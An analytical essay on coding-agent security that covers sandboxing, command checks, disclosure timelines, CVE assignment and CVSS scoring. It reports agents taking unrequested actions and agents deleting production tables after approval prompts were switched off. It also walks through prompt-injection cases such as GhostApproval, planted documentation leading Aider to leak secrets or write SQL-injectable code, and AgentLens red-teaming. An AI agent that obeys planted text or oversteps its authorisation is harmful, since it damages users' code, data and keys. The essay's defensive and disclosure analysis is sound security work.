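Sandboxes often leave keys readable. Penligent, citing Anthropic's documentation, notes that sandboxed commands in Claude Code still inherit credentials from the environment. By default they can also read the files where Amazon's cloud tools and the remote login program SSH store keys. Users can configure the sandbox to block both. Anthropic warns that any set-up with network access "can still leak data the agent can read".

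Removing the keys avoids this problem. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, keep the GitHub credential outside the machine. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code*, they also keep signing keys outside and route all Git traffic through a proxy.

An attacker who takes over the sandbox can still use the proxy while the session lasts. If the proxy accepts any request that the key would permit, a hijacked agent can damage the repository without holding the key. A proxy can reduce this risk by accepting only what the task needs, such as changes to one branch of the project. The arrangement suits services like GitHub, where requests have a known form, but is harder to set up for the many different keys on a developer's laptop.

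Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key can be used. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old log, though an automated attack could use it within seconds. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues permissions for a single part of a task and withdraws them when that part is finished. An agent that needed database access for one step would no longer have it if it read a hostile web page in the next.

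### Can a sandbox replace the check?

The case against command checks is strong when the attacker controls the command. A check has to predict from text what a command will do, which a sandbox doesn't, and the attacker can vary the text until the prediction is wrong. In the CARE paper's comparison, CARE was among the better guards but still missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. On this view, a check without a sandbox mainly prevents accidents.

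But a sandbox can only forbid actions that the task never needs. A coding agent must be able to change the project's files, so the sandbox also lets it delete them or weaken a test that was failing for good reason. If the task is to publish a new version of a package, the sandbox has to permit the upload, and the operating system has no way to check whether this is the version the user wanted to publish. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own isolation options, saying that a project folder the agent can write to can still be modified.

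Many unwanted actions are of this kind and involve no attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took unrequested, harmless-looking steps at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access control paper that addressed the problem. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation and permission systems on the same tasks, so nobody has measured how much either adds to the other.

The two arguments concern different actions, so the sandbox and the check could divide the work. The sandbox can handle the many routine commands whose effects stay in the project. The check then has to handle only the few that need to act outside the sandbox, such as uploads, deployments and changes to files that start programs. Codex already applies its command rules only to commands that would run outside its sandbox.

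A check works better in that position. It can block any command it can't parse, and ordinary work can still continue. It also needs only a short allowlist. Users would see fewer prompts and might read them, as they seem to do with Claude Code's plans, which they reject far more often than single commands.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. This is an obstacle for individual developers, who may give up on sandboxing when a build fails because it can't reach one website. The simplest set-up for them is probably a disposable container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and only the keys the task requires. An attacker who gets past the command check there can steal at most that copy, those keys and whatever the network settings let the agent fetch.

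## When does risky agent behaviour count as a vulnerability?

A flaw usually counts as a vulnerability if it breaks one of the product's security guarantees. A denylist is a guarantee that the tool will refuse certain commands, so an alternative spelling that gets one of them past the check breaks the guarantee, and the developers can fix the code that misread it. OpenClaw applies this test in its security guidance, which requires a report to demonstrate a bypass of a login, a policy, a sandbox, an approval or another documented boundary.

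The test is hard to apply to an agent tool because the tool's purpose is to act on text it reads. If a project's notes tell newcomers to install a package before running the tests, a good agent installs it. If an attacker wrote the notes and the package is hostile, the agent still installs it. No part of the tool has malfunctioned, and the vendor probably never promised that the model would recognise bad advice. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding flaws in agents, describes an agent's security boundary as "not well defined". Vendors and researchers have drawn it in different places.

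### Anthropic's rejection of GhostApproval

In GhostApproval, the approval prompt names a harmless project file, but that file is a symbolic link, so the edit changes a sensitive file elsewhere. Wiz reported this to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks that Claude Code is supposed to withstand. In its view, any mistake was the user's, because the user had authorised the change twice, by trusting the folder and by approving the edit.

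Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. A user who is shown the name of a settings file can't judge an edit that actually goes to the file controlling who may log in, so the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz treats whether the tool or the user should spot a deceptive project as a question of design philosophy, and doesn't claim to have the definitive answer. It adds that the majority of vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but its own table shows fixes from only three of six vendors.

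Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high, according to ITPro. Google owns Wiz, as reported in SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, so Amazon's and Cursor's ratings are better evidence of how an outside vendor judges the flaw.

Anthropic's first point is too broad, because if trusting a folder covered every later edit, Claude Code would have no reason to show the second prompt. The prompt exists so that the user can refuse a particular edit, so it must name the file that will change. Anthropic has a stronger case if it means that someone who trusts a hostile project is already in trouble, since running the project's tests could do as much damage. But a user who reads each prompt carefully is trying to avoid that damage.

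Claude Code also has two CVEs for reading a file through a symbolic link after the user had forbidden access to that file. Wiz's test used the same trick, but there the user had given approval without knowing what they were approving. The dispute is about whether such approval counts as consent.

Later versions of Claude Code resolve links and warn before a write to a sensitive file, which brings the tool closer to Wiz's position. Wiz asked whether its report had prompted the change, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic later said that this reply was an automatic one from its triage system, and that an earlier warning about links came from its own internal review. A vendor can add a protection without conceding that its absence was a vulnerability. Users then get the better prompt without an advisory that older versions lack it.

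### What OpenClaw rules out

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that all the people who can give orders through one gateway trust each other. It lists in advance the findings that the project usually closes without action. Some of these are mistaken, such as reports of missing signature checks in code that the project doesn't contain. Others depend on hostile strangers sharing one gateway, which OpenClaw doesn't support. The list also includes attacks that consist only of prompt injection, "without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass".

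OpenClaw's design advice explains this exclusion. Owners should first decide who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and rely on the model last, because they should assume someone will manage to manipulate it. The developers therefore learn nothing new from another demonstration that the model can be fooled, but they do learn something if a fooled model gets past one of those limits.

The gaps in the guard on OpenClaw's settings function illustrate the rule. The developers rated one of them as high severity even though only the owner's sessions could reach the function. According to their reasoning, reproduced by OSV, the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the owner. Rapid7, a security company, describes the attacker in an earlier gap in the same guard, CVE-2026-45001, as a "prompt-injected model". In both cases, the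 vulnerability was the incomplete guard, and prompt injection was only the means of attack.

This rule is consistent, but it means that a careful user's settings can produce a vulnerability where the default settings cannot. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without approval prompts, which the project calls intentional and "not a vulnerability by itself". If a planted instruction makes the model run a destructive command under that default, nothing has crossed a boundary. But a flaw that let a shortened option name past a more careful user's allowlist received a CVE, although that user was better protected. A product with fewer security guarantees can have fewer vulnerabilities, so a low CVE count may partly reflect a lack of safeguards.

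OpenClaw also promises less about approvals than users might expect, calling them "guardrails for operator intent". An approval covers the exact request and, where OpenClaw can identify it, one local script, but not everything an interpreter might load. Changing a second file that an approved script loads would therefore break no documented promise. Anthropic similarly cautions that an allow rule is not a security boundary around a program. Still, OpenClaw has published many advisories about bypassed approvals, so its developers treat approvals as more than a convenience. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance is inconsistent, since one passage lists approvals among the boundaries that matter but the prompt injection rule omits them.

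The newer version also adds two features to the list of exclusions, both on by default. One automatically approves a new device after checking its key over SSH, and OpenClaw gives a detailed technical defence of it. The other lets agents outside a sandbox read every session on the gateway, including other users' conversations. OpenClaw defends this by its general rule that one gateway is one circle of trust. The documentation gives its readers fair warning, but colleagues who share an agent may well expect more privacy. OpenClaw's site about its security programme also states that "Nothing is out of scope". The phrase refers to the parts of the software that the programme covers, but a researcher who reads only that site could easily file a report that the trust model rules out.

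### CVEs for what a model does

AgentLens, the system in Lv and colleagues' paper, uses a language model to audit other agents. It maps an agent's components and safeguards and looks for routes from outside text to a dangerous operation. For each route, it writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent along it. A finding counts if the unwanted behaviour occurs, and security experts check the results. AgentLens tried 70 routes in five open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 findings, 12 of which have CVEs.

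Confirmation here means that the agent did something harmful, which isn't quite the same as breaking a promise. The 12 CVEs fall into three groups.

| What happened | Aider | MetaGPT | Roo Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crossed a limit or left out a protection | CVE-2026-10174, CVE-2026-10177 | CVE-2026-19058, CVE-2026-19059 | CVE-2026-81836, CVE-2026-81837 |
| The model followed planted text | CVE-2026-10175 | – | CVE-2026-81833, CVE-2026-81834, CVE-2026-81835 |
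| The model wrote unsafe code on planted advice | CVE-2026-10176 | CVE-2026-19060 | – |

Most of the first group passes the usual test. Roo Code, for example, accepted changes to files outside the project folder. CVE-2026-10177, in Aider, is less clear. Aider asks the user before it fetches a web address but didn't check whether the address led to an internal service. In the audit, a planted document presented such an address as documentation, and the task told Aider to fetch it. Anthropic's argument about GhostApproval would apply here too, since the user requested the action and then confirmed it. Lv and colleagues also count harm caused by an agent's own users, including malicious users who share the agent with others. OpenClaw's rules exclude most such cases.

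CVE-2026-10175 concerns a mode of Aider in which one model plans a change and a second model makes it. In *paul-gauthier aider 0.86.3 Code Injection*, tchen200311 (2026) reported that text planted in a project's documentation led the first model to plan a change that would leak the project's secrets. The second model made the change, and Aider automatically saved it to the project's history. The user name matches the email address of Tao Chen, one of the paper's authors.

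According to the report, Aider is at fault because it skips a processing step that it applies to a user's own messages. Lv and colleagues call this step a protection, but the report describes it as handling Aider's built-in commands, file names and web addresses. Running it would probably not make the second model question a harmful plan written in ordinary language.

The test behind CVE-2026-10176 did not skip any checks. In *paul-gauthier Aider 0.86.3 Code Injection*, tchen200311 (2026) first had Aider write a database query that safely kept a visitor's input separate from the query's text. A planted "team coding standard" then called for an unsafe style that lets the input become part of the query (SQL injection). Aider rewrote the query to match the standard, used the same style in a new login function and saved the code without a warning.

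Programmers want a coding agent to follow their team's standard, so here the tool did its job with bad instructions. An attacker who can add a document to a project can often change its code directly. But reviewers may read a style guide less carefully than a login function, and the user in this test got dangerous code without being told it was dangerous. Both are good reasons to warn people, but they don't show which part of Aider is defective.

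The CVE records don't answer that question clearly. OSV's *CVE-2026-10176* (2026) places the fault in "some unknown functionality" of Aider's code generation. OSV's *CVE-2026-10175* (2026) places the other fault in `auth.py`, which the report describes as the file that Aider altered during the test. Whoever wrote the record seems to have mistaken the victim's file for part of Aider.

Such errors mislead people who rely on the records. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10176* describes a flaw that lets attackers inject database commands through Aider, as if the faulty query were in Aider itself. The query is in code that Aider wrote, so the danger is to the database of whoever later runs that code. A security team following this description would check Aider instead of the code it wrote.

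INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19060* (2026) classes the same kind of behaviour in MetaGPT as code injection by a local attacker in "an unknown function", whereas the Aider record lists SQL injection by a remote attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19058* (2026) identifies the function and file in which MetaGPT runs planted Python modules. Both MetaGPT flaws score 1.9 under CVSS 4.0, although only the second record has enough detail for a developer to start work.

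### What would a patch be?

MetaGPT's developers could protect against the planted modules by running them in a sandbox. No code change handles the unsafe coding standard as neatly. Aider could ignore all project guidance, but it would lose a useful feature. It could have a model judge whether the guidance is safe, but this would help only when the model was right. The most practical option is probably to scan new code for known unsafe patterns before saving it. This would catch the well-known pattern in the test query, but it would miss planted advice that weakens a program in a less familiar way.

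A different model might also reject the planted standard without any change to Aider, or accept it in a version that Aider's developers thought they had fixed. The affected version in the record, 0.86.3, is therefore just the one the researchers tested. OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, listed no fixed version at the end of November 2026. Its automatically generated advice is to validate input, which here is the project's documentation, and to restrict access to the vulnerable component, which is the part that writes code.

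A patch is much easier when the program itself runs what the model writes. Langroid, a library for building agents, had an agent that wrote and ran database queries. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* explains that an attacker who influenced the model could run programs on the database server if the agent's database account had the necessary rights (CVE-2026-25879). The fix parses each query, permits only those that read data, and blocks known dangerous patterns. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25879* gives 0.63.0 as the first fixed version. The developers could check the model's output before it reached the database, so they didn't have to make the model harder to fool. Aider has no equivalent place for a check, because its output is source code that someone else will run later.

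### A record for risky set-ups

The Langroid attack also depended on somebody having given the agent a powerful database account. Langroid's developers can't fix that choice, and it would be risky with any agent. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose that security teams keep a record of such set-ups, which they call agentic posture vulnerabilities. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and stands to gain if companies track these risks.

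The proposal covers cases in which every component works as documented but the combination is dangerous. Ordinary defects would still get CVEs and patches. Its example of an ordinary defect is CVE-2025-55284, the overly broad list of safe commands in Claude Code.

The main case involves a team of three developers who had switched off approval prompts for their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. The machines running the agents also held credentials for the company's production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents each deleted a table there. Both were temporary tables that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost any data, and a review found the deletions authorised.

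The company didn't class the deletions as security incidents, which was reasonable given the outcome. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table. The case meets all four of Salomon and colleagues' conditions:

1. The set-up lasts beyond a single event. The prompts stayed off and the credentials stayed in place between sessions.
2. It applies to work that people routinely give the agent, in this case debugging.
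3. The agent can cause a serious effect, here the loss of production data.
4. That effect goes beyond what the user authorised, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to investigate. Here the check was missing.

An alert about one deletion is closed once someone finds that the deletion was harmless, but the proposed record would stay open until the company changed the set-up or accepted the risk for a limited time, with a named person responsible. Salomon and colleagues suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and separate authorisation before any change to the structure of production tables. The company would then test every affected machine before closing the record.

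A security team could have reached these sensible measures without a new category. Standing permission to delete production tables is a familiar problem even when only people have it. Salomon and colleagues concede that they have not found a new root cause. They claim that a lasting record would help companies assign responsibility and confirm repairs, but they have only proposed studies to test this. The example is anonymised, and the records behind it are confidential.

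The record helps keep the company from treating the problem as solved once the prompts are back on. Prompts alone would be a weak check, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. Salomon and colleagues require proof that a check is reliable and warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". By their standard, the company should keep the record open until the agents can no longer delete production tables without an independent check.

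The fourth condition is the weakest part of the definition, because somebody has to decide which checks are "required". A company can use its own policy to decide, but a person who runs OpenClaw at home with its default settings may have none. It is then unclear whether the definition applies, even though the agent can reach the owner's files and keys. Salomon and colleagues accept that the line between their category and an ordinary gap in controls is partly a matter of judgement.

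Their approach does suit the case of the unsafe coding standard. A company that uses Aider could record that the agent follows documents outsiders can edit and saves code without review. It could then require approval for changes to those documents and human review of new code before use, without waiting for Aider's developers. But that record would be the company's own and describe its own set-up, so other Aider users would learn nothing from it, whereas even a CVE with the wrong file name alerts them to the problem.

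## How does a report become a public advisory and a CVE?

Most of the flaws in this survey became public through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and holds back the details until users can install a fix. The steps usually run in this order:

1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw or rejects the report, as Anthropic did with GhostApproval.
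3. The developers write a fix and release it.
4. The vendor publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and the first safe one.
5. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) publishes a record under a CVE number, which it may have reserved weeks earlier.
6. The researcher publishes a full account.

Steps 4 and 5 often fall on the same day, and step 5 sometimes never happens.

### Three reports to Anthropic

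Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point reported three flaws in Claude Code, and each went through these steps. Hooks ran without a clear warning, MCP servers started before the trust dialog, and Claude Code sent the API key to an address set by the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu published one full account of all three on 25 February 2026. The table counts days from each report.

| Flaw | Report | Fix | Public notice | Full account |
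|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August (day 36) | 29 August (day 39) | Day 219 |
| MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September (day 19) | 3 October (day 30) | Day 175 |
| API key (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December (day 61) | 21 January 2026 (day 85) | Day 120 |

The API key flaw took the longest to fix, at 61 days, although the change was simple in outline. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it contacts the server. The dates don't show how much of that time went into confirming the flaw, writing the fix or waiting in a queue. A short notice made the flaw public on day 85, and the full account followed five weeks later.

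Anthropic waited 3 to 24 days after each fix before it published a notice. This gives automatic updates time to reach users before attackers learn about the vulnerability, but people who update by hand have no reason to hurry until the notice appears.

The hooks flaw never got a CVE. The MCP flaw has the same severity score and did get one, so severity can't be the reason. Anthropic may have seen the hooks flaw as an unclear warning rather than a bug in the code, but the timeline doesn't include a reason.

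### How long should a researcher keep quiet?

A vendor could ignore a private report indefinitely, so researchers often set a deadline after which they publish anyway. Ninety days has been a common choice. Anthropic now finds many flaws in other people's software, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest.

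The new deadlines apply to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch is released, Anthropic will hold back the full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

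Anthropic's reason is that the old disclosure periods were based on the assumption that two researchers were unlikely to find the same bug at about the same time. Now that models search for bugs, someone else may find the same one within weeks, and that person may be an attacker. Keeping a bug secret for a long time therefore protects users less than it used to.

Only one of Anthropic's three fixes for the flaws Check Point reported met this standard. The hooks flaw was high-severity and took 36 days to fix. The API key flaw took 61 days, which would miss even the 45-day limit for less serious flaws. The policy covers flaws Anthropic reports to others, so it doesn't bind Anthropic's own developers. They have been faster more recently, taking four days to block the attack RyotaK found on Claude Code's automated workflows and six days to block the one Microsoft found.

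Volunteer maintainers may struggle to meet a 30-day deadline. Anthropic says that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. That share will rise because many of the reports were probably recent, and some that Anthropic sent without an outside review may be false alarms. But unless maintainers work much faster, the shorter deadlines will make many flaws public before there is a fix. Anthropic says it will include a patch or mitigation where possible and agree on a workable pace before it sends a project a large batch of reports.

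### Who may assign a CVE?

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE Program, mostly with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. CNAs assign most of the CVE numbers. According to Dumbris (2026) in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers*, there are several hundred CNAs, including operating system vendors, cloud providers, security research firms and large open-source projects. Each CNA has a scope, such as its own products, and works under a "Root", an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs.

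GitHub is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and assigns CVE numbers for projects it hosts. A maintainer drafts the advisory on the project's GitHub page and can request a CVE there. For example, according to MITRE, GitHub reserved CVE-2025-66032, the number for the flaw in Claude Code's check for read-only commands, on 21 November 2025 and published the record on 3 December at 18:16 UTC. CISA added its assessment 55 minutes later, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the flaw about four minutes after that.

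Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, explains that a maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without consulting anybody. To get a CVE, the maintainer has to go through a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), supply data in a fixed format and wait. Many projects therefore publish the advisory first and request a CVE later or not at all.

AI products have recently gained their own CVE numbering authorities (CNAs). On 29 April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that its CSAI Foundation had become a CNA. Dumbris calls it the first with AI infrastructure as its declared scope, which explicitly includes MCP servers. Many MCP servers are small projects by a single developer, who may never have dealt with a CVE. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*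 (Callahan, 2026), so it presumably no longer needs GitHub to assign CVE numbers to flaws in Claude Code.

When an AI company finds thousands of flaws in other people's products, there need to be rules for who assigns the CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets these rules for a six-month trial. The AI company may not assign a number if the product's supplier is a CNA. It must tell any other supplier that the supplier can choose a CNA, and it may assign the number itself after 72 hours if nobody else has. A person must validate each finding.

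Under the trial, AI companies also should not assign a CVE to a flaw that attackers could reach only in an unsupported set-up or one with no real security relevance. OpenClaw similarly closes reports that depend on hostile strangers sharing one gateway.

### 170 OpenClaw advisories without a CVE

OpenClaw strained this system in February 2026. Within three weeks of becoming famous, the project had published more than 200 GitHub advisories, and only some had CVEs. Companies asked the security firm VulnCheck, which is a CNA, about the rest. VulnCheck approached two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One didn't respond, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

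VulnCheck then went to a CVE working group and called "dibs" on 170 advisories. Calling dibs is an informal way for one CNA to tell the others that it plans to evaluate a flaw and may assign it a CVE, to avoid duplicate CVEs. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon said the company wanted to make sure the flaws had CVEs before attackers exploited them, and that client interest had prompted the request.

MITRE objected that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that a CNA can't use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot" just because that supplier has published many advisories. The working group closed the request, and VulnCheck accepted that a mass claim was probably the wrong format.

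MITRE's objection had merit beyond procedure, because a blanket claim would have reserved 170 flaws for one company before the company had evaluated each one, and some might not have qualified. But no other CNA had come forward to do the work. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore said this was a situation where "being overly pedantic is silly".

VulnCheck got most of what it wanted by going through the flaws one at a time. By 6 May, according to flyingpenguin, 413 published CVE records named OpenClaw. VulnCheck had assigned 376 of them, GitHub 34 and MITRE 3. The tracker Radical Notion had 680 by early June. One of the next records was for a flaw in how OpenClaw's command check parsed shell options. OpenClaw already had an advisory for the flaw, but VulnCheck reserved a CVE number on 10 June and published the record a day later, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) shows.

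As of August, some high-severity OpenClaw advisories still had a GitHub identifier but no CVE, according to Kodem's list *openclaw vulnerabilities*. In one of them, GHSA-j472-gf56-x589, alternative names for a PowerShell option could get past the allowlist check. This looks like the mistake OpenClaw made in February with shortened options for `sort`. That earlier flaw has two CVEs, CVE-2026-32059 and CVE-2026-28363. Dibs is meant to prevent such duplicates.

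### Does a flaw still need a CVE?

Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, asked in the same debate why anyone needs a CVE for a flaw that already has a public, documented GitHub advisory. He would treat all sources as equal. Leonardo Lanzi, who leads the Italian response team GARR-CERT, agreed that a central archive is a single point of failure.

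The CVE Program nearly lost its US federal funding in 2025, until CISA stepped in at the last minute. *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the US government has been the programme's only funder since it began, and proposes a global catalogue that other countries would help to fund and run. DIVD, a Dutch group that reports vulnerabilities, has replaced MITRE with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as its Root, citing US budget cuts and shifting priorities in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*.

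GCVE, whose database this survey has drawn on, also runs a decentralised system of identifiers as an alternative to CVE. GCVE (2026) describes a draft method for outsiders to publish corrections to a CVE record under a separate but matching identifier, so that readers can tell the correction from the original. A method like this could help with records such as the Aider one that lists the victim's file as the faulty component.

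For now, a company that relies on automatic tools mostly sees vulnerabilities that have CVEs. Gooding says vulnerability scanners, patch management systems and compliance rules are largely built around CVEs. Bressers expects other identifiers to matter more in the long run and says the better security teams already use them, but he also sees many groups that "disregard anything that isn't a CVE".

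GitHub's own alerts don't fill the gap, because its Dependabot service warns developers about a vulnerable package in their project only if GitHub staff have reviewed the advisory. Gooding cites a Brazilian-led 2026 study of more than 288,000 GitHub advisories, which found that GitHub had reviewed about 8% of them. Some advisories on OpenClaw's own page had not reached GitHub's central database. This probably explains why flyingpenguin found only 113 in the database in May, when the project's page had already listed 255 in March.

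Dulaunoy's proposal works for anyone willing to combine the sources. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin did this for OpenClaw with a public tracker that compares them every hour. The tracker also has to check the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, because the databases list some flaws under them. This is a lot of work for one product, and most companies use hundreds. With a shared number, companies don't each have to work out that two notices describe the same flaw.

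### One flaw, three scores

GitHub gave CVE-2025-66032 a score of 8.7 using version 4.0 of the CVSS formula, and the NVD gave it 9.8 using version 3.1. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reproduces the inputs behind both scores. In both, the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no existing account, and gets the highest rating for potential damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

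User interaction is the only shared input on which the NVD and GitHub scores differ. It records whether someone other than the attacker has to do something. The NVD, using CVSS 3.1, chose "none". GitHub chose "passive", which exists only in version 4.0 and means that the victim does something ordinary without knowingly overriding a protection. GitLab also used version 3.1 but chose "required", and its score is 8.8.

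CVSS version 3.1 is simple enough to check by hand. The score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place.

- Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, when all three kinds of damage are high.
- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*. The first three factors after 8.22 stand for the network route, the low complexity and the missing need for an account. The last, *u*, is 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does.

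The NVD's choice gives an exploitability of 3.89 and a total of 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. GitLab's choice gives an exploitability of 2.84 and a total of 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. Changing this one answer about the user lowers the flaw's rating from "critical", which starts at 9.0, to "high".

Version 4.0 sorts combinations of inputs into groups that experts have ranked and derives the score from the group, instead of multiplying factors. With "none" for user interaction, this flaw would score 9.3 under version 4.0. So about half of the gap between 9.8 and 8.7 comes from the change of version, and the other half from the different value for user interaction.

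GitHub's answer better fits a programmer working at a laptop. According to Anthropic's notice, an attacker has to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context. On a laptop, the user lets that content in by pointing the agent at a project or a web page. The NVD's answer fits an unattended workflow that reads every new bug report, where nobody on the victim's side has to do anything. Claude Code runs in both settings, but each score can include only one answer.

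### An attack that may fail because the model says no

CVSS has no input for how likely the model is to follow planted text. Tests by Trajectory Labs showed that this likelihood varies widely between models. A flaw that an attacker can reach only through the model gets the same score whichever model is used, even though it is less dangerous with a model that rarely follows such text.

The closest input is attack complexity, which covers obstacles an attacker has to overcome. GitHub, GitLab and the NVD all rated it low. The attack route is also debatable. The CVSS 3.1 specification counts an attack as "local" when the victim opens a malicious document, even if the document came over the internet, and a hostile file in a downloaded project is much like that. A web page that the agent fetches by itself is closer to a network attack. The last two scores in the table were calculated from the formula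 and are not published ratings.

| Reading of the attack | Route | Complexity | User interaction | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NVD's | Network | Low | None | 9.8 |
| GitLab's | Network | Low | Required | 8.8 |
| A hostile file counts as a malicious document | Local | Low | Required | 7.8 |
| The model's resistance counts as an obstacle | Network | High | Required | 7.5 |

There are good reasons to leave the model out of the score. The score should describe the flaw, which is that the check approves a dangerous command whoever proposed it. OpenClaw's developers reason similarly when they don't treat the model as a trusted party. A vendor can also replace the model from week to week, and nobody would want to rescore every old flaw each time. Even if the model usually refuses malicious instructions, an attacker who plants them in a thousand projects needs only a few agents to obey.

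But security teams use these scores to decide what to patch first, so it matters whether an attack works every time or only occasionally. CISA's assessment handles this better. It uses a separate method, SSVC, which asks a few questions instead of computing a number. For CVE-2025-66032, CISA recorded that a demonstration existed, that the technical impact was total and that attackers could not automate the attack. The CVE Program recommends that AI companies in its trial add similar assessments to their records where practical.

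CVSS 4.0 also has an optional input for how far attack code has spread, which lowers the score when no attack code exists. This input is blank in the NVD's copy of the record. Teams can fill it in themselves, but many read only the score at the top.

### The NVD stops analysing everything

For most of its history, the NVD tried to enrich every CVE, meaning that its analysts added a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, ended this practice on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). All CVEs still go into the NVD, but NIST now enriches by default only those in a priority group.

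There are three such groups, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). The first contains flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within a day. The second contains flaws in software that the US federal government uses. The third contains flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 presidential order defines it, including operating systems, container environments, web browsers, login systems and security products.

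NIST labels all other CVEs "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Users can email NIST to request analysis of a specific CVE, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has supplied one. It also moved unenriched CVEs that it had listed before 1 March 2026 out of the queue.

NIST attributes this to the volume of CVE submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Analysts enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. According to VulnCheck figures reported by The Hacker News (2026), about 10,000 flaws from 2025 had no CVSS score. Condon credited NIST with setting clear expectations but warned that many flaws now have "no clear path to enrichment" for organisations that rely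 on NIST for it.

Agent tools are not among the categories of critical software, though the containers that some of them use as sandboxes are. No Claude Code, Cursor or OpenClaw flaw appeared in CISA's catalogue when Radical Notion counted. An agent tool can still qualify if federal agencies run it, which may well be true of the large commercial products but is less likely for a hobbyist's MCP server.

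The database had gaps before April. In early February 2026, NIST's page for a Claude Code flaw still showed "NVD assessment not yet provided" next to GitHub's score, which was the only one available for judging how urgent the flaw was. The flaw let code inside the sandbox create a missing settings file, whose hooks then ran outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started.

With one score per flaw, readers will mostly stop seeing disagreements like the one between 9.8 and 8.7. The single score won't be more accurate, because nobody checks the assigner's answers. The assigner is usually VulnCheck for OpenClaw and has been GitHub for Claude Code. An AI company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own product will also score them, and it has a reason to prefer low scores. An outside assigner can also get an input wrong, as GitHub did when it rated the loss of API keys as a "low" loss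 of confidentiality.

The loss of the list of affected products is less visible. GitHub's record for CVE-2025-66032 gives the vendor as "anthropics" and the product as "claude-code", because those are the names on GitHub. NIST's analysts entered them as "anthropic" and "claude_code", in the standard form that many scanners look for. Without that step, a scanner has to recognise whatever name the assigner chose. Trackers already have this problem with Cursor, which appears under two vendor names.

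David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, welcomes the change because it pushes companies to concentrate on flaws that attackers are using. He recommends using CISA's catalogue and measures of exploitability. This is sound advice for the operating systems and servers that dominate the catalogue, but for coding agents it would currently mean ignoring every flaw in this survey except those in Langflow.

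### Changes since April

The number of CVEs has kept growing. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. By mid-September there had been more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the total had already passed 100,000. If both counts use the same method, about a third of the CVEs published by then came in the last two months.

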